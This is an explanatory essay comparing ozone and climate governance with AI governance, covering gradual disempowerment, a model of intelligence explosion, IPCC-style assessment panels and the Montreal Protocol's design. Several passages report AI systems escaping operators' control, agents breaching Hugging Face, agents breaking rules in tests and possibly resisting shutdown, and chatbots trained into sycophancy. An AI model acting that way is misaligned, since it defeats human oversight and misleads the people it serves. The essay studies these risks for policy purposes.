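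Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do most of what people do, institutions lose that reason to serve them, even if no AI system ever rebels. People's losses of influence can also reinforce each other. Companies that rely on AI might use their wealth to push laws and culture towards more automation, and voters with less economic power would find it harder to object.

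Oil states give this idea some support, because governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, is the usual counterexample. A popular remedy, suggested in the Resources article, is to invest revenue from AI in a permanent public fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil. Such a fund would replace people's wages, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about bargaining power, and people who live on payments from the state have little to withhold from it.

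This scenario is closer to the slow decline of an ice sheet than to the other climate ideas. It has feedbacks but no known threshold, and people could reverse it for a long time after it began. Some indicators exist, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, but nobody knows how low would be too low, and that share could fall a long way while elections continued to work normally. Stopping would help as long as people had the power to insist on it, so the point of no return would come when they lost that power, perhaps with no single event to mark it.

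### AI that speeds up its own development

The strongest candidate for a real tipping point in AI is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and years of progress happen in months. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because an improved system can be put to work on the research almost at once, while new chips need factories that take years to build. If AI systems matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power to run than today's systems, one leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers, or more.

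New ideas also become harder to find as research goes on. Whether the feedback wins depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. In the usual definition, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Let A be software efficiency and R cumulative effort, so that A is proportional to Rʳ. Once AI does all the research, the effort added each year is itself proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

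R^(r−1)

If r is less than 1, progress slows as research accumulates. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is greater than 1, each advance speeds up the next. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that, with r at those levels and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

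The effort needed for a given speed-up depends on how far r is above 1. In the simple model here, a tenfold speed-up requires cumulative effort to grow about 13-fold if r is 1.9, but 100,000-fold if r is 1.2. In the second case, software would have to become about a million times more efficient, and it could easily reach some limit before then.

Other bottlenecks could stop the process. Training runs can take three months or more, and the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. The most important dispute may be over computing power for experiments. The feedback can continue on existing hardware if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and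 colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed.

Hattiangadi and colleagues' objection that nobody has a road map is fair about the particular discoveries required. But Chan and colleagues give a condition under which progress accelerates and say which measurements would show that the condition fails. Most proposals for AI points of no return don't do this. Chan and colleagues write that some tentative extrapolations point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". This is weaker than the flat prediction of full automation by 2028 that their critics suggest they make.

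Outsiders cannot check this condition today, because estimating r requires data on how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, and most of that data is private. Chan and colleagues want governments to make companies report it. They believe productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. As with Greenland, scientists can describe the mechanism much better than they can say where the threshold is.

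Stopping would help much more than it would with an ice sheet, because the feedback runs in data centres, which people can switch off. Passing r = 1 is therefore not itself a point of no return. Chan and colleagues worry that progress would be too fast for governments to make decisions, and that AI systems might escape their operators' control in the meantime. They write that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close", and ask for ways to pause particular AI research workloads to be ready beforehand.

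### The time budget

The ozone negotiators had far more time than some AI forecasters think is left.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper (June 1974) to the Montreal Protocol (September 1987) | 13 years 3 months |
| The same paper to the end of nearly all CFC production in rich countries (January 1996) | 21 years 6 months |
| The same paper to expected recovery over the Antarctic (about 2066) | 92 years |
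| The ozone hole paper (May 1985) to the Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months |
| Start of formal talks on the Protocol (December 1986) to its adoption | 9 months |
| December 2026 to the mid-2028 date in Chan and colleagues | About 18 months |
| December 2026 to the end of 2027 | About 13 months |

The last row reflects a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). In the update's title, the group forecasts an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". Such dates change often, and the comparison is only as reliable as they are. If the explosion is fifteen years away or never comes, governments have about as long as the ozone negotiators did, or longer.

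How long governments have been warned about AI also depends on the starting point. Counting from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, would give them sixty years' warning, but for most of that time there was nothing to measure or restrict. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, were writing about a chemical that factories were already making by the hundred thousand tonnes.

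Even the shortest forecast, 2027, leaves just enough time to negotiate a treaty as quickly as the Montreal Protocol, which took nine months of formal talks, if talks began at once. But it leaves no time for the years of research and preparatory meetings that came before those nine months, or for the fifteen months or so that the Protocol then took to come into force.

Once countries agreed to limit AI, the limits could take effect faster than those on CFCs did. Rich countries needed years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol to replace CFCs in refrigerators, foams and factories, and the atmosphere will take most of a century to recover. A company can halt a training run the same day, and the danger does not keep growing afterward unless the model has already leaked or escaped.

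The shortage of time would matter most for correcting mistakes. Governments were able to tighten the 1987 cuts twice while the damage to the ozone layer was still building slowly. An AI agreement reached a few months before an intelligence explosion would leave no time for such revisions. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Governments would then have to decide now what evidence would be enough.

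## An IPCC for AI: what scientific assessment panels can and cannot do

If governments want to decide in advance what evidence would justify limits on AI, someone has to gather and judge that evidence. Governments gave this job to the IPCC for climate change and to several panels for ozone, one of them made up largely of engineers from industry. These assessment panels review existing research and report to governments what researchers know and how sure they are.

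AI already has two scientific assessment bodies. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) noted that both critics and supporters call the newer one, a UN panel, an "IPCC for AI". The nickname is a little misleading, because governments approve the IPCC's most widely read text line by line but have no say over what the UN panel writes. The UN panel also publishes in months rather than years and depends much more on what private companies choose to disclose.

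### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's 195 member governments pay for its small permanent staff, while the scientists who write the reports work unpaid. A report goes through these steps:

1. Governments commission the report and approve its outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau of scientists then selects them, aiming for a balance of disciplines and regions. For the cycle that ended in 2023, it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
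3. The authors review published research. The 234 authors of the 2021 volume on physical science cited more than 14,000 papers.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to respond to every comment, and the 2021 volume received about 78,000.
5. Delegates from the governments meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line, until no government objects to any sentence.

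IPCC authors can refuse changes to a report's summary that contradict the full report, but they can't stop governments from removing material. Some figures in one draft summary grouped countries' emissions by income, and delegates removed them at a meeting in Berlin in 2014. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts the whole process at five to seven years. In return, governments find it hard to disown the result. Geden (2025) explains that the approved summary becomes the official view of climate change, which delegates at the UN climate talks usually don't question. They can argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

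IPCC authors also use fixed terms for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. When they can also estimate the finding's probability, they use a second set of terms, in which "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

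These terms let readers follow how confidence in a finding grows. The IPCC's First Assessment Report (1990) said that natural variation might still explain most of the warming seen so far. The Second Assessment Report (1995) reported a "discernible human influence". The Third (2001) called it likely that people had caused most of the recent warming, the Fourth (2007) called it very likely, and the Fifth (2013) called it extremely likely (at least 95%). The Sixth (2021) called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

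### The ozone treaty's engineers

Governments convened expert panels in 1988 and 1989 to carry out the reviews that the Montreal Protocol requires. One covers atmospheric science and another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), has no close equivalent in climate governance. Its members judge whether users can do without a chemical, how soon, and at what cost.

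Much of that knowledge was in companies and had never been published in a journal. TEAP therefore set up committees for refrigeration, foams, solvents, fire protection and other uses, and recruited many of their members from the firms that made or used the chemicals. The fire-protection specialists, for example, knew that testing, training and leaks released far more halon than putting out fires did. Users could cut most of those emissions while keeping all their extinguishers.

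In 1989 TEAP's predecessor concluded that countries could phase down the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. A year later, governments meeting in London agreed to phase them out completely by that date. TEAP also advises governments on exemptions, such as the one that let asthma inhalers keep using CFCs for years. Governments nominate TEAP's members and set its questions, but they do not edit its reports line by line.

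An engineer whose employer sells a product has a conflict of interest when judging whether the world needs it. Rivalry provided some protection, since competing suppliers and their customers sat on the same committee and would quickly object if somebody overstated a difficulty. Most CFC users also cared about keeping food cold or circuit boards clean, not about using CFCs to do it. The method worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a pesticide that many growers wanted to keep, and experts on that committee disagreed about how much of it farmers could give up.

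### The proposals of 2023

Two weeks before the British AI safety summit of November 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an "IPCC for AI" in the Financial Times. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman 2023) reproduces the article. They argued that politicians did not understand AI well enough to regulate it. Their proposed International Panel on AI Safety would tell politicians which models existed, what each could do, and where the technology might be in three years.

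They admired the IPCC for doing no research of its own and making no policy, which they thought protected it from conflicts of interest. But they wanted computer scientists to run their panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Such a panel would lack the intergovernmental approval process that makes the IPCC's findings hard for governments to disown.

Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Seven people wrote it, including Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They wanted the panel to focus on safety and security, to have stable funding and no regulatory power, and to protect companies' intellectual property so that firms would share detailed information. The panel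 would also go beyond reviewing published work by helping to produce new measures of AI progress where agreed ones were missing.

Executives of AI companies were thus among the first to propose a body to assess their own companies. Their motives may have been good, and they knew better than most people how little governments understood about AI. But a panel that can't regulate is also about the mildest form of oversight a company could propose.

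In 2024, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous, inclusive and politically accepted at once, so they recommended two. The UN would run a slow process with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write a yearly report limited to the risks of the most advanced systems.

### What governments built

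Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an independent report, at the 2023 summit with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 (UK government, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*). The second was published on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), with contributions from more than 100 experts. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but that the experts had full discretion over the content.

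The UN's panel differs considerably from the one Pouget and colleagues had recommended. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They publish one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see fit, and these must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may not cover military AI.

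The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

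The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio therefore leads both of the main international assessments of AI. This should make them easier to coordinate, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than if they were independent.

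The panel first met in March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) ranges from crop forecasts to child safety. Among its main findings:

- AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of measuring them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, went from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.
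- No scientific guarantee exists that AI agents will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence of cases in which they did not.
- Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%.
- People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them.

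The members also say they do not yet know whether time saved on particular tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. The evidence they cite on jobs is mixed. Employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect.

The International AI Safety Report's most important general point is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for firm proof of a danger, they may have no time left to prevent it.

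### Speed

If governments had commissioned an IPCC report when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it would have come out between late 2027 and late 2029. Even the IPCC's quick reports are slow by the standards of AI. In December 2015, governments asked for its special report on 1.5°C of warming, and they received it in October 2018.

The IPCC can take years over each report because the main findings of climate science change slowly. In 1990 it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 its likely range was 2.5 to 4°C, so the old estimate was still a reasonable guide after thirty years. Measurements of AI capabilities can go out of date much faster. A minister who relied on the January 2025 score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, would have been badly misled within about a year.

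The UN panel shows that 40 people from around the world can work much faster than the IPCC. The panel wrote its preliminary report in just over three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Its first brief, on the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, appeared on 21 September, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

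The UN panel's faster schedule leaves less time for checking. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the long cycles of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart allow extensive review of drafts, and that the UN panel's briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version" and says wider consultation with outside experts will follow the preliminary report. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026).

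This may be too slow if forecasts of rapid AI progress are right. The extrapolations cited by Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028, when the panel will have published only one or two full reports. The short briefs may matter more, because each could answer one disputed question well, as Watson's Ozone Trends Panel did for ozone.

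### Evidence that companies keep

Public institutions own most of the thermometers, satellites and ice cores used in climate science and publish the readings, so scientists in different countries can check each other's work. In AI, much of the best evidence belongs to the companies being assessed. The UN panel notes that these companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results the companies choose to share.

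Suleyman and Schmidt recognised this problem. They hoped companies would voluntarily report to a trusted body and that, if companies did not, the body could still compile public information. The interim version of Bengio's safety report used only published sources and had no way to take in confidential ones.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accuse the UN panel of inconsistency. Its members criticise developers for assessing themselves, but base many claims about what AI can do on evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel had little else to use, and a report that ignored company data would have been badly out of date. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the members should explain how they correct for bias in these sources. They could, for instance, mark which findings an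 outside tester has reproduced.

If a panel had confidential access to company data, readers would have to take findings based on that data on trust, whereas they can check an IPCC finding by looking up the papers behind it. Laws that force companies to publish test results would avoid this problem, except for results that could help somebody build a weapon.

Some of the evidence doesn't exist yet, so no review can supply it. The American legal scholar Kevin Frazier has compared the IPCC with the CERN laboratory as models for AI, and CERN's main attraction is that it can produce new evidence. Its member countries pool their money to build machines that none of them would pay for alone, and its scientists run experiments rather than summarise other people's. A similar laboratory for AI could test AI models itself and study why they don't follow instructions.

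A CERN-style laboratory for AI safety would cost far more than a panel of volunteers, because research on the most capable systems requires enormous computing power. It might also need to build such systems to study them, which some supporters of the laboratory would consider part of the danger. And it might not be able to publish its results as freely as CERN does, because some could help people carry out cyberattacks. For most purposes, a testing body with a legal right to examine companies' models would be the cheaper option. The UN panel says that institutions able to make independent assessments are still "embryonic".

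### Disagreement among the experts

By the time the IPCC began work, climate scientists agreed on the basic mechanism of warming and argued mainly about how much warming to expect. AI researchers disagree about more basic things, and in surveys their estimates of the odds of a catastrophe vary widely. An assessment panel can either report what nearly everyone accepts or set out the rival views and the evidence for each.

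Members of the UN panel describe its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement. Yet the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures disputes readers ought to see. They want the panel to present competing positions and to grade its confidence, as the IPCC does.

Only some of the IPCC's terms for uncertainty would suit an AI panel. The panel would need a defensible way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before calling it "unlikely", which means a chance below a third, and nobody has one. The confidence scale would be easier to adopt because it doesn't require a number. A panel could say that there is strong evidence that AI agents sometimes break rules in tests, and limited evidence with little agreement on whether more capable agents would resist a shutdown. Governments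 would learn a lot from seeing those two ratings together.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, thinks the IPCC model itself is biased. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel calls an IPCC for AI "a historic mistake". He argues that the IPCC overstates the dangers of climate change and plays down good news, and that official statements by international bodies push scientists towards an artificial consensus. In 2024, Ireland's adviser made a similar but milder complaint about Bengio's interim report, calling its general tone "excessively negative".

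Other critics, Pouget and colleagues note, say the IPCC's predictions have been too optimistic because governments had to agree on the wording. Its old forecasts can now be checked. In 1990 the IPCC predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because some greenhouse gases, including CFCs, rose less than it had assumed. Arctic sea ice, however, shrank faster than most of the models in the 2007 report had projected. That report also contained a baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the IPCC tightened its procedures afterwards. Errors in both directions are hard to reconcile with a consistent bias towards alarm.

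Broughel's worry about conformity is more reasonable, and it applies more strongly to AI, where the science is younger and today's minority could easily be right. That is a good reason to publish dissent but a weak reason to have no panel, because without one ministers would hear from whichever experts had the best lobbyists.

A consensus can also be vague about responsibility. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives. It also writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", without saying that companies trained them in a way that rewarded flattery and then released them. Salvaggio fears that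 governments will copy this language into policies that leave companies out.

The wording Salvaggio quotes is loose, and his version is more accurate, but he overstates how thoroughly the panel left people out. Its members also write that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of the harms from AI persuasion and manipulation. A company's responsibility for its model also does not make everything the model does "engineered behaviour", as he puts it, because a company can be fully responsible for a fault it neither intended nor understood.

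Salvaggio considers the IPCC the better example because it states plainly that human activity causes global warming. But the phrase "human activity" doesn't distinguish subsistence farmers from oil companies, and the figures that governments removed in Berlin were meant to be more specific.

### Independence and government approval

Tucker and colleagues complained in July 2026 that nobody could tell whether governments would filter the UN panel's findings in this way. The panel had written in the preliminary report that it had full discretion over the content. In September the UN said that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". In this respect the panel is more independent than the IPCC.

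Governments keep some influence over the panel. They appointed its members and can reconsider its terms of reference during a review in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. They also provide much of the money. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from eBay's founder. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel has not published the amounts donated or any conditions attached.

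Independence from companies is harder to judge. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest to the UN before and after appointment, but the public can't read the declarations. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues say their criticism is not evidence that anybody has captured the panel. They want the panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and to set up a committee that can make members stand aside.

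Including some industry members is probably worth the trouble. United Nations University (2025) reviewed earlier scientific panels and recommended drawing on private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. TEAP managed this tolerably well by including people from rival companies and from their customers. Four industry members out of forty could hardly control the UN panel, and without them it would know less about how companies build and test their models.

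The greater weakness may be that governments have so little stake in the findings. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a modest link between governments and the panel, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for influence. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes.

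Line-by-line approval would have given the United States, which has most of the computing power and many of the leading companies, a veto over each sentence. It might also have given American officials a reason to stay involved, whereas now they can dismiss the panel as a body they voted against. But approval only binds governments that want to take part, and the administration that voted against the panel also decided in January 2026 to leave the IPCC.

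| | IPCC | TEAP | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How is the climate changing, and what could be done? | Can users do without this chemical? | What are the risks of the most capable AI? | What are AI's opportunities, risks and effects? |
| Who writes | Several hundred scientists | Technical experts, many from industry | About 100 experts | 40 experts |
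| Government control of the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | None | Comments from advisers | None |
| Time between main reports | 5 to 7 years | 4 years, with yearly updates | About 1 year | 1 year, with briefs in between |

### Did assessment lead to action?

Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, thinks that scientific assessment helped them, though not simply because scientists told governments the truth. Until the mid-1980s, several countries had their own assessments, and each side could cite the one it liked. The international assessment of January 1986, in which about 150 scientists took part, largely ended this by giving negotiators one set of forecasts to argue from.

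If Parson is right, the assessment helped produce a treaty because governments shared it, even though its forecasts had missed the ozone hole. This should encourage people who want an AI panel to report before the science is settled. But a shared assessment can also delay action. The American Academy's low 1984 estimates gave sensible people a reason to wait, and an AI panel that confidently reported a small risk might do the same.

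Parson gives even more credit to the technology panels, which made deeper cuts seem practical and told companies how to achieve them. The timing is consistent with his view, since the 1989 finding on CFCs came shortly before the London phase-out. But by the spring of 1988, scientists had already tied the ozone hole to CFCs and DuPont had promised to stop making them, so nobody can say how much the panels added. Their influence is easier to see in small decisions such as exemptions, for which governments had to explain to TEAP's specialists why no alternative would do.

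Several IPCC reports preceded major climate agreements, but this timing is limited evidence that the reports helped produce them. The first report, in 1990, preceded the framework convention of 1992, the second preceded the Kyoto Protocol, and the fifth preceded the Paris Agreement. Governments often schedule reports to arrive before conferences, so some of this pattern would appear even if the reports had no influence. The fourth report, in 2007, preceded the Copenhagen conference of 2009, which failed to produce a binding treaty. Global emissions have risen by more than half since 1990.

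Pouget and colleagues say that progress on problems such as climate change requires shared scientific understanding, but accept that such understanding doesn't guarantee cooperation. The climate record supports the latter point. The claim that shared understanding is necessary holds better for treaties than for domestic laws. Oregon, for example, banned CFC sprays in 1975, more than a year before the National Academy of Sciences reported.

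Parson has argued that governments should copy the ozone technology panels for climate. The IPCC reviews ways of cutting emissions, but its authors are mostly academics, and no treaty requires a government to adopt what they find feasible. An AI equivalent of the ozone panels could judge whether a proposed safeguard works, what it costs, and whether inspectors could verify that a company uses it. The UN panel has begun by listing more than 40 types of governance instrument, and it found that people rarely measure how well these instruments work.

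Copying TEAP would be difficult for now, because its engineers began work after governments had agreed to cut CFCs. Companies knew the market would shrink, so they had good reason to help find alternatives before their rivals defined them. AI companies face no such limits, and their engineers would be deciding whether restrictions are practical while their employers still hoped to avoid them. Their position would be closer to that of the growers who used methyl bromide than to that of the firms that used CFCs to clean circuit boards.

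## Why countries joined: treaty design and national incentives

The engineers on the ozone panels could do their work because nearly every country eventually joined the treaty and stayed in it. This is surprising because the ozone over any country depends on the whole world's emissions, so a country that stays out gets most of the protection anyway without having to change its factories. If enough governments stay out for this reason, no country is protected.

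### What the treaty requires

The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), limits each country's production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, imports 10 and exports 60 consumes 50. The consumption limit binds countries that have no CFC factories, and the production limit binds those that export most of what they make. Governments need figures only from factories and customs posts, and don't have to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators.

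The treaty also restricts trade with non-members. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the rules as later amended. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. They also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. They considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have affected electronics, but decided this wasn't feasible.

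These trade penalties depend more on whether a country keeps to the treaty's limits than on whether it has joined. Members may trade with an outsider that supplies data showing it keeps to the limits. A country that joined but never accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. Taiwan could not join because most countries don't recognise it as a state, but it kept to the limits, partly to avoid the trade bans.

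Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year, according to UNEP's *Article 5*. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them in 1987, so their combined allowance was roughly 570,000 tonnes a year. The world was then emitting about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs. If both countries had used their full allowance, they would have undone most of the cuts made elsewhere.

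In London in 1990, governments therefore added a Multilateral Fund. Rich members pay into it, and it covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its executive committee has seven members from each group of countries, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group. By November 2023 contributions had reached $5 billion, according to the Stimson Center.

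The last important device is the adjustment, which lets members tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without asking each parliament to ratify the change. They try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it, usually six months after they receive formal notice. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

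### Barrett's game

The economist Scott Barrett treats environmental treaties as games in which each country acts only in its own interest. The numbers below are invented, but the structure follows his work.

Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut CFCs. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 and is worth 1 to each of the ten countries. Each country also gets 1 from trade with each of the other nine. If nobody cuts, each country gets 9 from trade. If everybody cuts, each gets 10 − 3 + 9 = 16.

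All ten countries would prefer the second outcome, but they won't reach it because they are in a prisoners' dilemma. A country that cuts spends 3 and gets only 1 back, so it is better off by 2 if it stays out, whatever the others do.

Now suppose that members stop trading with non-members. If k other countries have already joined, the choice is between these payoffs:

joining: (k + 1) − 3 + k = 2k − 2
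staying out: k + (9 − k) = 9

| Other countries already in (k) | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, trade ban | Stay out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

With the ban, a country does better by joining once six others have joined. Each new member then makes joining more attractive relative to staying out, until all ten have joined and none wants to leave. But it is also stable for nobody to join, since the first country to act alone would see its payoff fall from 9 to −2. The treaty therefore needs a way to bring in a large group together. At Montreal, governments agreed that the Protocol would take effect only after at least 11 ratifications by countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no country had to act alone.

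Banning trade with a country that quits is also a more believable threat than starting to pollute again. In the game, each of the nine remaining members would lose 6 by polluting again. If they banned trade with the outsider instead, each member would lose 1 and the outsider would lose 9. With only three members, however, a ban would lose each member 7 in trade and each outsider only 3, so the threat is weak until the group is large.

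Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Depending on the problem, the limit can be fewer than three countries or at least 200. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a new climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but doubted that strong trade restrictions would be a credible or legitimate way to do so. His doubt is understandable, because nearly everything that countries trade takes energy to make. A serious climate ban would therefore cover most of world commerce, whereas the ozone ban covered some chemicals and a list of appliances.

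The history broadly fits the game. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a shrinking refrigerant market for countries outside the pact and a tipping point after which they more or less had to join. India had planned to expand its CFC industry and at first resisted. India and China both joined after the import ban had begun and rich countries had agreed to the fund, so their decisions can't show whether the ban or the fund mattered more.

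### The American figures

The United States was never in the position of the countries in Barrett's game. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008) compares the two treaties from the American point of view. Its Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, are close to the Environmental Protection Agency's. Its Kyoto figures are based on estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Billions of dollars, for the US only | Montreal, with other countries | Montreal cuts by the US alone | Kyoto, with other countries | Kyoto cuts by the US alone |
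|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Most of the Montreal Protocol's benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. There is reason to doubt forecasts that span almost two centuries, and the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. It also chose a low discount rate, which gives a lot of weight to people not yet born. But the estimated benefits of the United States acting alone were 65 times the cost, so acting would have been worthwhile even if the agency had greatly overestimated them.

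If the figures are roughly right, self-interest alone justified American cuts, and the treaty's purpose was to bring in other countries. About $2.2 trillion of the expected American benefit depended on those countries making cuts too. The first contributions to the fund, which Sunstein puts at $240 million from all donors, were small by comparison.

Kyoto would have imposed large costs on the United States and brought it very little in return. Sunstein admits that the zero in the last column rests on his assumption that American cuts alone would make no real difference to the damage. Before the negotiations ended, the Senate had voted unanimously against any climate treaty that did not bind developing countries within the same period. The ozone treaty would also have failed this condition, because it gave developing countries a ten-year delay.

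Sunstein concludes that perceived national costs and benefits explain most of the difference. The positions of Europe and the United States give his view some support. European governments resisted cuts in CFCs but favoured cuts in greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse, so neither was consistently more supportive of environmental protection. In replies published with the article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison understates how different the two problems are and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan thought that Americans might be more willing to pay for climate policy as insurance against a catastrophe.

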